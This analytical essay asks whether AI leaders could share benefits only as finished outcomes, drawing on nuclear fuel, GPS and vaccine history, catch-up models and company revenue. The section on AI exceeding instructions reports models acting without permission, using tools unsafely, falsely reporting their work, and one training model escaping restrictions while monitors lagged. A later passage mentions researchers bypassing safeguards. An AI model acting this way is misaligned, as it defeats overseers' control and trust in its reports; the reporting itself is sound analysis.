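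Most of this knowledge is about running and supervising a reactor. It does not enable Turkey to design a reactor core, forge a pressure vessel or manufacture the fuel. Turkey wants eight more reactors and has been discussing them with Russia, Canada, China and South Korea, which suggests it does not expect to build them alone. This is only weak evidence, since countries with long nuclear experience also buy foreign designs, and Akkuyu has not started up yet. Turkey may have become a more demanding customer, because it is asking for its own industry to have a large role in the next plants. Uğur Çevik, a nuclear scientist at Ankara University, says in DHA's *Uzmanlar, Akkuyu NGS'nin Türkiye açısından önemini değerlendirdi* that the project brings Turkey far more than electricity.

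Electricity, like fuel, can also help a follower build AI, and Calea Europeană mentions plans for a data centre at Akkuyu.

### Presence, data and authority

The supplier keeps its methods to itself by doing the work directly, so it has to work on site. Rosatom's site in Turkey covers about ten square kilometres. The arrangement is also expensive for the supplier. Costs have exceeded the original estimate of $20 billion, and Russia has provided another $9 billion for 2026 and 2027. Rosatom is looking for investors and may sell up to 49% of the project to those the Turkish government approves.

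A malaria campaign would need less money but more intimate access. The supplier's teams would have to enter villages and homes. They would need medical records to know who is pregnant or already taking other drugs, and legal authority to test and treat people. An AI that ran a bank's payments would need customers' account details and permission to move their money. In each case the recipient reveals a great deal to the supplier, which may use the data to improve its AI.

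The recipient can keep more control by giving its own staff some of the work. A local doctor could approve every prescription, or a bank employee could approve every large payment. But the doctor would then learn which patients get which dose, and the campaign could go no faster than doctors approved prescriptions. The supplier reveals the least knowledge when it works alone, but this also requires the most trust from the recipient.

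### An AI that exceeds its instructions

Unlike a pill, an AI with access to a hospital's records and equipment can do things that nobody asked for. A service performed by AI is therefore acceptable only if the AI keeps to the actions and systems that the recipient has agreed to.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model for complex tasks with less human help, in October 2026. On 28 September it announced that it would not do so, over safety concerns (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In tests, the model sometimes continued with a project without asking permission and used outside tools when it was unsafe to do so, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes giving users a false account of what it had or had not done. The press accounts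 give no figures for how often this happened, so it is unclear how unreliable the model was.

In ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and having it keep working when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved at persisting with difficult tasks. The trade-off is especially hard for a supplier of finished outcomes, which needs an AI that can complete a long job without help. Such an AI will meet many obstacles that it could get around by doing something unauthorised. False reports are also worse here, because a recipient who cannot see the method depends heavily on the AI's account of what it did.

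According to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), OpenAI planned to reuse the model's base for further reinforcement learning and new GPT-6 models, and to study what had caused the problems. By November, OpenAI was testing a GPT-6.2 Astra, but its distillation tests provide little evidence about whether that model stays within scope.

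Models that OpenAI has released may have similar faults. Mint reports that in simulations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two older OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks through software suppliers. Monitoring can help only if people act on the warnings. On 20 September, a different OpenAI model, still in training and supposed to be offline, got around its restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half more hours. A delay like that could do serious harm in a hospital or a bank.

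A recipient could give the AI narrow permissions, record its actions and approve the risky ones by hand. These precautions would make the service safer, but they would also show the recipient's staff more of how the AI works, so a supplier trying to leak as little as possible would have a reason to resist them.

### From selling access to selling work

AI companies still mostly sell access to their models. Pplware's *Anthropic pondera preços dinâmicos para tokens de IA*, citing the company's filing for its stock-market listing, reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage and the rest from subscriptions.

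In May 2026, Anthropic formed a services company with the investment firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman and the bank Goldman Sachs. The venture had $1.5 billion in backing, including about $300 million each from Anthropic, Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman and $150 million from Goldman Sachs, according to Small's *Anthropic Just Unveiled a $1.5 Billion AI Joint Venture* (2026). It launched as Ode in July. Its engineers work with Anthropic's to build Claude into the operations of mid-sized businesses. SVDaily's *Anthropic Teams Up With Blackstone, Goldman Sachs for AI Company* (2026) gives community banks, manufacturers and regional health systems as examples of organisations that lack the staff to do this themselves.

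Ode's clients mostly receive tools. Le Fil IA's *Ode, la société d'Anthropic soutenue par des fonds de capital-investissement* (2026), a French news summary written by AI agents, reports that most of Ode's several dozen clients pay a fixed fee for custom software. They own the software and can keep using or resell it without paying royalties. Fewer than 10% pay performance bonuses, but Ode wants to increase that share.

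One client, LogicGate, sells software for managing risk and legal compliance. For a few million dollars, Ode built it an AI agent that cuts the time to set up a new customer from 120 days to 90 or fewer. LogicGate owns the agent outright and is selling it to other companies. The accounting and advisory firm Baker Tilly is also getting tools for its own staff, designed around its own methods, according to Bacudo (2026), in *Baker Tilly teams with Ode & Anthropic on AI tools*. Neither client gets a copy of Claude, but this is close to the opposite of an outcomes-only model because Ode is paid to leave its clients with abilities they can use themselves.

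Some other contracts come closer to selling results. OpenAI lets certain large customers pay only when its AI completes a task, such as handling a support request, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lets Some Customers Pay Only When AI Performs* (2026). Sierra, co-founded by OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, charges only when its AI agent resolves a case without human help, as Exame's *O fim da cobrança por tokens?* (2026) explains. These clients want resolved complaints and have little use for the model itself. But the agent talks to the public, so a rival could pose as a customer and collect its answers for distillation.

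Contracts priced by outcome are rare. Mondaq's *Outcome-Based Software Pricing* examined 65 software companies and found only four that charged entirely by outcome, all in customer service or similar work, where successes are easy to count. The American government has started buying ChatGPT by the token. In FedScoop's *The government is buying AI by the token. It should buy results*, a former Defense Department official argues that this rewards vendors for long answers, and reports finding no agreement that prices access to a model by its results. But a Pentagon pilot that began in September pays AI vendors only for the costs they eliminate.

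Credit for an outcome can be hard to assign. A shop's sales may rise because of its AI agent, a new advertisement or Christmas, and PYMNTS notes that the agent's seller and the shop can end up arguing about the cause. Such arguments are easier to avoid when the supplier does the whole job, as it would in a malaria campaign.

The financial case for selling results should get stronger as models improve. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has pointed out that telling someone to restart a computer is worth less than a dollar, while helping a drug company rearrange a molecule could be worth tens of millions. A company that charges the same rate for both gives away most of the value of the second answer. But Amodei also expects companies to keep selling access to their models for longer than many people assume, because access lets programmers build on each new model's abilities. A company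 can sell both, but selling results does little to stop rivals from learning from its best model while it also sells access to that model.

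## Whether finished outcomes alone could carry the benefits

To help the world through finished outcomes alone, a leading developer would have to stop selling access to its best model and give up most of its present income. It would also have to find out what everyone needs and then produce it. Even so, some people have argued that a developer would earn more this way.

### Selling what the machine makes

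The commercial argument is that the owner of a machine that can build anything should use it and sell what it builds, because customers pay far more for a finished product than for the computing used to make it. One version compares the cost of writing computer code. A fast programmer who charges $100 an hour and writes 400 working lines in an eight-hour day costs $2 a line. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo model, at $0.002 per 1,000 tokens and about ten tokens a line, cost 100,000 times less. If a model could write code as reliably as the programmer, its owner could open a software company, undercut everyone else and still keep most of the difference. The company could earn even more by selling one product to thousands of customers.

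Selling finished products should also be safer than offering the AI itself to the public. A customer who buys an accounting program cannot make it write malware, and the AI's owner can review each job before accepting it. Public access to the AI would encourage imitators, some of whom might give their version away and destroy the market.

The factor of 100,000 is misleading, though. The $2 also pays for someone to find out what the client wants and fix whatever goes wrong. And the high margin would last only until several companies had such a machine, because competition would then push the price of finished software down towards the cost of the computing.

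OpenAI and Anthropic have grown mainly by selling use of their models rather than finished outcomes. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) gives Anthropic's revenue as $41 million in 2023, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. The company expects charges for usage to remain "the substantial majority of total revenue for the foreseeable future." *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.96 billion.

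OpenAI's revenue for that quarter was about $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Much of its business is subscriptions, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that about 100 million people pay for ChatGPT. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) reports that its annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier.

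Anthropic's figures are more reliable than OpenAI's, because Anthropic published them while preparing to sell shares to the public, while OpenAI's come from unnamed people who know its finances. The figures are also hard to compare because Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners as its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of these sales. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year, so this accounting difference could be large.

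None of this shows that selling access is more profitable than selling results would be. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, and Anthropic lost $567 million. Neither company has a machine that can build anything, and neither is far ahead of the other. Their growth is good evidence that selling access is the quickest way to expand in a close race, but weak evidence about what a developer with a long lead should do.

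Access on this scale is also hard to police. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. If the share was the same in the first half of the year, those customers paid roughly $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion in six months. Under an outcomes-only model, they would have had to ask for each result.

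The main financial obstacle is that selling access pays for the computing that keeps a developer ahead. OpenAI has committed to around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. If a developer stopped selling access, its lead would shrink unless it quickly replaced that income or found investors willing to wait.

### How long a follower takes to catch up

A simple model shows what the developer would get in return. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose a follower is 12 months behind, measured in months of work at the leader's present pace. The follower would move at the same pace by itself, but leakage speeds it up by a fraction k. After t months the leader has done 12 + t months of work since the follower's starting point, and the follower has done (1 + k)t. They draw level when

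12 + t = (1 + k)t, so t = 12 / k.

If leakage makes the follower 50% faster than the leader, the follower catches up in 24 months. If the leader delivers only finished outcomes and this cuts the follower's speed advantage to 10%, catching up takes 120 months.

Those eight extra years depend heavily on the assumption that the follower learns only from what leaks from the leader. A follower can also learn from published research, open models and other companies' products. If these add *s* to its pace, it catches up in 12 / (*k* + *s*) months. The leader might also accelerate, for instance if its AI begins to do its research. If the leader moves at *a* times its old pace and the follower gains nothing from this, the time becomes 12 / (1 + *k* − *a*) months, and the follower never catches up if *a* is at least 1 + *k*.

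| Help from leakage (k) | Months to catch up | With other sources adding 0.4 | If the leader speeds up by a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 | 13 | 48 |
| 0.2 | 60 | 20 | Never |
| 0.1 | 120 | 24 | Never |

When the follower can also learn from other sources, cutting k from 0.5 to 0.1 delays it by only about 11 months. If the leader speeds up by 25%, the same cut determines whether the follower ever catches up. So withholding knowledge helps a leader most when it is already pulling away and has few rivals whose work the follower could copy instead.

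The value of k is also fixed in the model, although a follower has less to copy as it catches up. If k starts at 0.5 and shrinks in proportion to the remaining gap, the follower halves the gap in about 17 months but never fully closes it. To overtake the leader, it would have to do better research itself.

### Who would stop the sales?

A company might be able to reduce leakage by changing what it sells, but a country would find this much harder. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce nearly all the world's output just by growing faster than everyone else.

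Large economies do not normally grow faster than small ones because of their size. Davidson argues that they might once AI and robots can do all the work, because a country could then turn its output into more workers. In his simple version, output follows

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − c·Y₀·t),

where Y₀ is output at the start and c is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is c times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast and its share of the world keeps rising. Trade weakens this result, since countries that trade with each other grow as a bloc. To outgrow the rest, the leader would need more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter, though Davidson thinks a lead in AI could plausibly take it past half.

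Davidson is fairly convinced by the objection that other countries would copy the leader's technology. Firms in the leading country compete with each other, and each can earn more by selling abroad. To stop the technology from spreading, the government would have to block sales that make the country richer. Most of the world's factories and workers are abroad, and the leader's AI is most valuable when combined with them. Davidson imagines American AI systems telling German workers how to build new kinds of robots in existing German factories. The American companies might take most of the profit, but the robots and the people who built them would be in Germany.

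He tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only through a well-coordinated effort to stop diffusion. He thinks this would most likely happen if the United States and its allies extended their export controls on AI chips. A small group that had seized power might also do it.

A single company would find it easier to refuse sales that help its rivals, but it would have very few factories. In one of Davidson's examples, a company acquires $1 trillion of machinery that can copy itself every month. After nine months it has $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion the rest of the world has. He would bet against machinery doubling that fast at first, although he later came to think it more plausible. An outcomes-only supplier doesn't need to own most of the world's machinery, but it would also have too few factories. If it rents them from others,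 it has to tell their staff how to make its products.

One reply to Davidson is that technology would leak at human speed, too slowly for others to keep up with a leader advancing at AI speed. Suppose AI lets the leader advance 100 times faster than normal, and foreign engineers take six months to buy, take apart and copy a new product. By the time they finish, the leader has made 50 years' worth of ordinary progress and the copy is obsolete. Spies would also learn less, because few humans inside the leading project would know how anything worked.

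The reply assumes that the engineers have no comparable AI. If they do, it should speed up copying at least as much as inventing, since someone with a product to study has more clues than someone starting from nothing. A follower six months behind might have AI that speeds up its copying, but not enough to keep pace. The leader's AI might also start improving more slowly while factories were still changing over to the new technology, which would give followers several years to catch up.

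If knowledge does leak from products at human speed, supplying finished outcomes has a clear advantage over giving access to the AI. Foreign engineers would have to reverse-engineer a product at their own pace, unless they could use the leader's AI to do it at the leader's pace. A country that sold both would therefore be helping its rivals with their research.

### What the leader learns from its customers

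Selling access also helps the leader, because a developer can improve its AI by learning from how people use it. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, includes this gain in a model of competition between a leader and a follower. The model tracks how far the leader is ahead in the quality of its AI (Δx), how much more widely it uses AI in its economy (Δz), and how much more hardware it has. If hardware is plentiful, a simplified version without the constant terms is

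rate of change of Δx = λ₁·Δx + β·Δz

rate of change of Δz = ρ·Δx + λ₂·Δz.

A negative λ means a gap tends to shrink by itself, for example through imitation. A positive λ₁ means better AI speeds up further progress in AI. β measures how much the leader learns from wider use, and ρ measures how much improvements in AI widen its use.

The two gaps can keep growing together even if each would shrink alone. With both λs negative, this happens when β × ρ is greater than λ₁ × λ₂. Suppose each gap alone would shrink by 10% a year, and β and ρ are both 0.15. The lead then eventually grows by about 5% a year. If β falls to 0.05, the lead eventually shrinks by a little over 1% a year. A developer that stopped selling access might lower β, since it would see far fewer uses of its AI.

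A supplier of finished outcomes would learn more about each use, however. If it repaired a bridge, it could go back and check whether the bridge held up, which a company that only sells access to its AI may never hear. But it would learn only about the kinds of work it had already thought of doing.

Sytsma's simulations suggest that losing this learning from use would rarely be decisive. His summary, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, describes 4,000 runs with widely varying assumptions. In 40% to 60% of them, depending on how long the initial advantage lasted and how fast investment responded, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's and the gap was still growing. Better AI sped up further AI progress in 96% of those cases. In another 82 runs the leader gained this advantage without that feedback, almost always by spending its gains on computing hardware. Learning from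 use alone produced it only in "vanishingly rare" cases.

A developer whose AI speeds up its own research could extend its lead with few customers if it could still pay for computing. For a developer without such an AI, losing the income from selling access looks more dangerous than losing the data from users.

These percentages depend on the range of assumptions Sytsma chose to try, so they are not probabilities. The model also treats AI as a perfect substitute for human labour and assumes people can deploy it reliably. It has only two blocs, so no third country can sell the follower what the leader withholds. That omission matters a great deal, as the column for other sources in the catch-up table shows.

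### Benefits that consist of knowledge

The outcomes-only model works well for recipients of things like vaccines, electricity and repaired bridges, which are useful whether or not anyone understands them.

Education is different because the benefit is the student's own understanding. A supplier can solve a student's equations without making her any better at algebra. It could send teachers or offer an AI tutor, but either would be supplying knowledge. Most of what schools teach is already in libraries and would not help a rival developer. The main danger is that rivals would use the tutor's answers to train their own models, which can happen whatever the lessons are about.

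In science, outcomes are harder to separate from knowledge. A mathematician who hears only that a conjecture is true can rely on it in later work, but usually wants the proof, because its methods may solve other problems. A supplier that withholds the proof to protect those methods also withholds much of the result's value. Some scientific results are useful as finished outcomes, though. Biologists can use a predicted protein structure without knowing how an AI predicted it, and a doctor can use a list of drugs that are dangerous together. But the supplier would choose which questions to answer, and scientists often don't know which question matters until they have studied the answer to another.

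Much practical knowledge is valuable because people can apply it themselves, repeatedly, at almost no cost. A family that knows that boiling water makes it safer to drink can protect itself every day, whereas no supplier could boil everyone's water for them.

Finished outcomes alone could carry only part of the benefit of local adaptation. A supplier could give a farmer drought-resistant seed and tell her each week what to do with it. But she may notice that one corner of the field floods before any satellite detects it, and if she understands why the seed needs dry roots, she can respond the same afternoon. The supplier could teach her only that much, but it would then be transferring knowledge, and millions of farms would need a great many such explanations.

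Most countries owe much of their growth to foreign technology. An outcomes-only supplier would still provide the better goods, but it would try to prevent at least some of the learning that comes with them.

### Doing all the work

Even where finished outcomes would be good enough, somebody has to produce them. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to Nolan, and more than 11,900 customers that had each spent at least $100,000 in the previous year, according to Financial Express. Anthropic can serve more than two of these large customers per employee because the customers' own staff decide what to ask Claude, check the results and fit them into their work. A supplier of finished outcomes would take over all of these jobs.

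AI could deliver many of its benefits as finished outcomes, but the supplier would still have to choose whom to serve first. About 250 of Anthropic's customers had spent $10 million or more, and the five largest provided around a quarter of its revenue. A company with limited capacity could profit by serving only its biggest clients. Poor countries would probably wait longest unless somebody paid the supplier to help them.

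The malaria campaign shows how much labour a single service can take. If 250 million people a year needed treatment and each team could treat 50 people a day on 250 days a year, the supplier would need 20,000 teams for this one disease. Shipping pills to existing clinics would take far fewer of the supplier's people, but the clinics' staff would then have to know how to use the pills.

The supplier also has to discover what people need. A customer with access can try a hundred ideas for a few cents each and keep the one that works. A nurse might find that the AI is good at predicting which patients will miss their appointments, a use nobody at the developer would have thought to offer. If the developer supplied only outcomes, she would have to know that such a prediction was possible, ask for it and wait. Project Glasswing's backlog of security flaws shows how quickly a queue can build up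 when an AI produces results faster than people can deal with them.

Companies that own scarce equipment, such as ASML with its machines for printing chips, could also slow the supplier down. If a leading developer needed those machines, ASML could demand a large share of the profits or wait for a follower to make a better offer. The developer might use its AI to design a replacement, but that would take time, during which ASML could help the follower. Machines that make other machines would eventually free a supplier from some of these limits, as long as it didn't let recipients have them.

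### What slower adoption would cost

If recipients get AI's benefits later because the supplier has to do everything itself, the delay could be very expensive. One 2026 estimate values each year of faster AI adoption in lagging economies at about $42.6 trillion, more than a third of the world's yearly output. That is about $7,900 for each of the 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China, where the average income is around $4,200 a year.

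The estimate comes from a model in which machines gradually take over an economy's many tasks from people. As they do, growth speeds up, eventually reaching about 18% a year. Rich economies take 15 years to automate fully, and poorer ones follow the same path ten years later. After 25 years, average income in the poorer economies is only about a fifth of what it would have been without the lag. The $42.6 trillion is the gain from shortening the lag by one year, with future income discounted at 4% a year.

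The lag exists largely because machines are expensive and wages in poor countries are low. A robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money if it replaces a worker in Seattle who earns $65,000, but not one in Lilongwe, Malawi, who earns $2,000. If the cost of machines halves at a steady rate, the model gives the lag as

lag = halving time × log₂(cost disadvantage).

A country where machines are ten times less attractive relative to labour, with costs halving every three years, therefore lags by about ten years.

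Each assumption is open to doubt. Most mainstream economists expect AI to add only tenths of a percentage point to annual growth, which would make the loss far smaller. The model leaves out trade. It also assumes that robots will do nearly all physical work and that poor countries will eventually automate as fully as rich ones. If many poor countries never do, the loss from falling behind could be larger than the estimate.

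Applying the figure to the outcomes-only model takes some care because the formula doesn't account for whether a developer keeps its methods secret. A factory in Malawi that cannot afford robots would gain little from access to the best AI, so ending that access would not necessarily add a full year to the lag. The estimate also measures income, and a free dose of malaria medicine can save a life while adding almost nothing to income. An outcomes-only supplier could therefore make people healthier even as their economies fell further behind, but they would depend on the supplier's generosity for anything they couldn't afford.

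### A lead of four months

The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open models, which anyone can download and run, trail the most capable models by about four months. This limits what a developer gains by withholding access, because a rival or malicious user who cannot get the leading model today can expect to download a comparable one in about four months.

A short lag also limits the harm to everyone else. If recipients had to wait four months for an open model instead of using the leader's, and this delayed their whole economy by four months, the loss would be about $14 trillion, based on the estimate of $42.6 trillion a year. The true figure should be much lower, because people usually take years to put a new model to productive use, and a few months' delay in getting it need not delay everything that follows.

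The lag might grow if developers stopped selling access, since some open models may have learned from the leading ones. A small change to the catch-up model can illustrate this. Suppose a follower moves at 80% of the leader's pace by itself, and each month of lag lets it copy enough to add another 5% of the leader's pace. The lag will then settle at four months, where copying makes up the missing 20%. If the leader halved the follower's gain from copying, the lag would settle at eight months, and if it cut the gain to a fifth, at 20 months.

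I chose these numbers to produce a lag of four months, and nobody knows how much of the real lag depends on access. If only one company stopped selling, open developers could still learn from the others. Some companies' unreleased models may be much further ahead than the models outsiders can test, so the leader's lead could be longer than four months.

A developer with such a lead could compromise by selling access to a model about as capable as the best open one and providing only finished outcomes from anything stronger. Followers would learn little from the weaker model that they could not already learn for free. Students would have a tutor, nurses could look for their own uses, and the developer would not have to do everyone's work. But the developer would lose the customers who pay for the newest model, and there may be many of them. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI's sales surged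 after it launched GPT-6 in September, then stalled, in large part because a later model, GPT-6.2, had a lacklustre debut.

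## Dependence on a supplier who keeps the knowledge

A developer might solve its money problem and still supply the world with finished outcomes. A country that gets its malaria pills, electricity and software repairs this way may be healthier and richer than ever, but it cannot provide these things itself, nobody else can supply the same quality, and it cannot force the developer to continue. The objection is that the country's welfare now depends on a decision somebody else could change at any time, even if the developer is neither greedy nor cruel.

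In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit calls this kind of relationship domination. One party dominates another when it can interfere in the other's choices without having to consider the other's interests. Pettit's classic case is a slave whose master happens to be kind. The master may never give a harsh order, but the slave still has to keep him in a good mood. A recipient country might likewise drop a tax on the supplier or an investigation into it before the supplier had made any threat.

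A supplier who merely stops helping is less clearly interfering with anyone. But Pettit counts some exploitation of urgent need as interference, such as when a pharmacist will sell a desperately needed medicine only on extortionate terms. The malaria supplier would be in that pharmacist's position once clinics had stopped stocking older drugs and the country had shut down its own research. Cutting off the pills then could leave patients worse off than if the help had never started.

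Ordinary trade also makes people depend on each other, usually without domination. A town needs its bakers, but a baker who turns a customer away loses a sale, and the customer can buy from another baker. An outcomes-only supplier faces much weaker checks. No other firm knows how to make its best products, and it may be a state that no foreign court can command. It also needs little from recipients, because it takes over work that their own staff and factories used to do.

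Dependence on a supplier is more dangerous for things that need continuous supply, such as pills and electricity, than for something built once, such as a bridge. Access to a hosted AI is even easier to lose, since the supplier can switch it off for everyone in an afternoon.

### Nuclear fuel

Most power reactors need enriched uranium, in which the share of the isotope uranium-235 has been raised from 0.7% to between 3% and 5%. The same machines can enrich uranium to about 90%, which is enough for a bomb. From the 1950s the United States therefore sold enriched fuel to friendly countries and kept the enrichment technology secret, much as an outcomes-only supplier would.

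Under a 1963 agreement, the United States promised to fuel India's Tarapur power station for 30 years. India tested a nuclear explosive in 1974, and four years later Congress banned nuclear exports to countries that would not open all their nuclear sites to inspectors. American deliveries ended, and France took over the supply in 1982. The United States had a serious reason to stop, but every other customer could see that a new American law might override its own supply agreement.

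Customers had already had a scare in 1974, when the American government stopped taking new uranium enrichment orders because its plants were fully booked. By then Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had founded the enrichment company Urenco, and France was leading an enrichment consortium called Eurodif. In 1975 Brazil, which had counted on American fuel, signed a deal with West Germany that included enrichment technology. When that technology disappointed, Brazil's navy secretly developed its own centrifuges.

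The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs a fuel bank meant to make it unnecessary for countries to enrich their own uranium. Since 2019 it has held 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, enough to run a large reactor for about three years. A country that loses its normal supply in exceptional circumstances can buy from the bank at market prices if it accepts IAEA inspections. Some earlier proposals would have required customers to give up enrichment, and many developing countries objected, citing the "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The bank does not have this requirement.

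No country appears to have drawn on the fuel bank, so nobody knows how well it would work in a crisis. It did not persuade Iran to stop enriching uranium. Iranian officials point out that Iran bought an indirect 10% stake in Eurodif under the shah and received no enriched uranium after the 1979 revolution. But enrichment also gives Iran the option of a weapon, so this complaint is poor evidence that Iran enriches because it fears losing its fuel supply.

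### Satellite navigation

In 1983, after Soviet fighters shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, President Reagan promised civilians free use of the Global Positioning System (GPS). The US military kept a precise, encrypted signal for itself and its allies. It also deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, so a user's position could be off by 100 metres.

President Clinton ended the deliberate blurring of civilian GPS signals in May 2000, but by then the European Union was planning its own system, Galileo. The better American service didn't change European minds, probably because the United States could have restored the blurring whenever it liked. It didn't announce until 2007 that its next satellites would lack the feature. The US Defense Department lobbied against Galileo, while the French president, Jacques Chirac, warned that Europe would become a vassal without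 it. Ministers approved the project in 2002, and Galileo began service in 2016 after costing the EU more than €10 billion.

China approved its satellite navigation system, BeiDou, in 1994, two years before the Taiwan Strait crisis to which people often trace it. A retired Chinese officer later claimed that two missiles went astray during the crisis after their GPS signal disappeared. Nobody has confirmed this, and the incident can at most have strengthened the case for BeiDou. China also tried to share Europe's system, Galileo, agreeing in 2003 to put €200 million into it, but the Europeans excluded China from the encrypted service and the security decisions. China completed its own global system in 2020.

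### Launches for Symphonie

In the late 1960s France and West Germany planned two experimental communications satellites called Symphonie. Europe's joint rocket kept failing, so the two countries asked the United States to launch the satellites. The Americans agreed on condition that nobody used them commercially. Commercial use would have meant competing with Intelsat, an international network in which the United States held the largest share. American rockets launched the satellites in 1974 and 1975.

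European governments approved their own rocket, Ariane, in July 1973, when they already knew the American position. It first flew in December 1979 and won about half of the world's commercial launches within a decade. The Symphonie condition, which French accounts often credit for Ariane, more likely helped the project's supporters win the argument over money. European countries had been building a rocket together since the early 1960s, and France had put a satellite into orbit by itself in 1965. Ariane's later success also owed a lot to the American mistake of moving commercial satellites onto the Space Shuttle and then banning most of them from it after the *Challenger* disaster.

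Japan received some of the knowledge behind American rockets and still built its own. From 1969 the United States let American firms license rocket technology to Japan, but the firms kept some components sealed, and Japan needed permission to launch satellites for other countries. Japan first flew an all-Japanese replacement, the H-II, in 1994.

### Vaccine doses and the Pandemic Agreement

During the Covid pandemic, poorer countries mostly had to wait for vaccines. COVAX, the international scheme for sharing them, had planned to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered fewer than one billion. Rich countries had bought much of the early supply, and India, home of the scheme's main manufacturer, held back exports when its own epidemic worsened.

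The makers of the mRNA Covid vaccines offered doses but kept their manufacturing know-how. Moderna promised not to enforce its Covid patents during the pandemic, yet declined to teach others its process. In June 2021 the World Health Organization backed a programme to develop the technology at Afrigen, a small company in Cape Town, and pass it on to manufacturers in other developing countries. Afrigen used the published sequence of Moderna's vaccine to make its own version in the laboratory by early 2022, without Moderna's help.

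Turning that into a factory product took much longer, and demand collapsed before Afrigen had an approved Covid vaccine. Knowledge alone would not have been enough. Another South African company, Aspen, obtained a licence in 2022 to package and sell Johnson & Johnson's vaccine under its own name, but received no orders. A country that wants to be independent also needs buyers to keep its factories busy between emergencies.

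The Pandemic Agreement, which countries adopted in May 2025 and WHO describes as legally binding, was meant to prevent a repeat. Under Article 12, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO rapid access to 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests during a pandemic emergency. They would donate at least 10% of production and reserve the rest of that share at affordable prices. The commitment to share knowledge is weaker. Under Article 11, countries are to promote technology transfer on "mutually agreed" terms, which the text explains as willingly undertaken, so a company in Moderna's position could still refuse.

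Neither promise is in force. Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* reports that countries cannot sign and ratify the agreement until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits from them. They missed their May 2026 target. After a ninth round of talks in November, they recommitted to finishing in time for the May 2027 World Health Assembly, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

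The dispute is about what poorer countries get for supplying virus samples and genetic sequences. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that richer countries want companies to be able to use the sequences anonymously, which would make it hard to hold companies to a promise of vaccines. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that positions converged somewhat in September, but delegates were still discussing which pathogens the system should cover. Ramakrishnan writes for Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries.

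Virus samples are one of the few things vaccine makers need from poorer countries. Indonesia stopped sharing samples of bird flu around the start of 2007, after learning that a foreign company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine. Four years later, WHO members agreed on a framework under which companies that use such flu samples promise vaccines or other help in return. Recipients without such leverage tend to do badly. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, find that international benefit sharing has rarely reduced power imbalances, and warn that "sharing" AI may reproduce dependency.

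### The cut-off of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, AI customers learned how quickly a supplier can withdraw its models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a government letter that arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. The letter barred all foreign nationals from the company's two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The government cited national security but gave no details. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* explains that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not reliably check its users' nationality.

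The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had got around Fable's safeguards and made it identify software flaws. Anthropic replied that weaker models already on sale could find the same flaws. According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the order was the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

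European officials could do little but complain. The EU's digital commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, wrote in a post that "Europe is an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (quoted in German in News.at's *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle*, 2026). Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* (2026) reports that G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to get around the block.

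The US government first restored access to Mythos 5 for certain American organisations. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026), citing the news site Semafor, puts their number at more than 100. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the government lifted its remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to work with it on standards for future models. Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day, but most foreign organisations that had been promised Mythos still had to wait.

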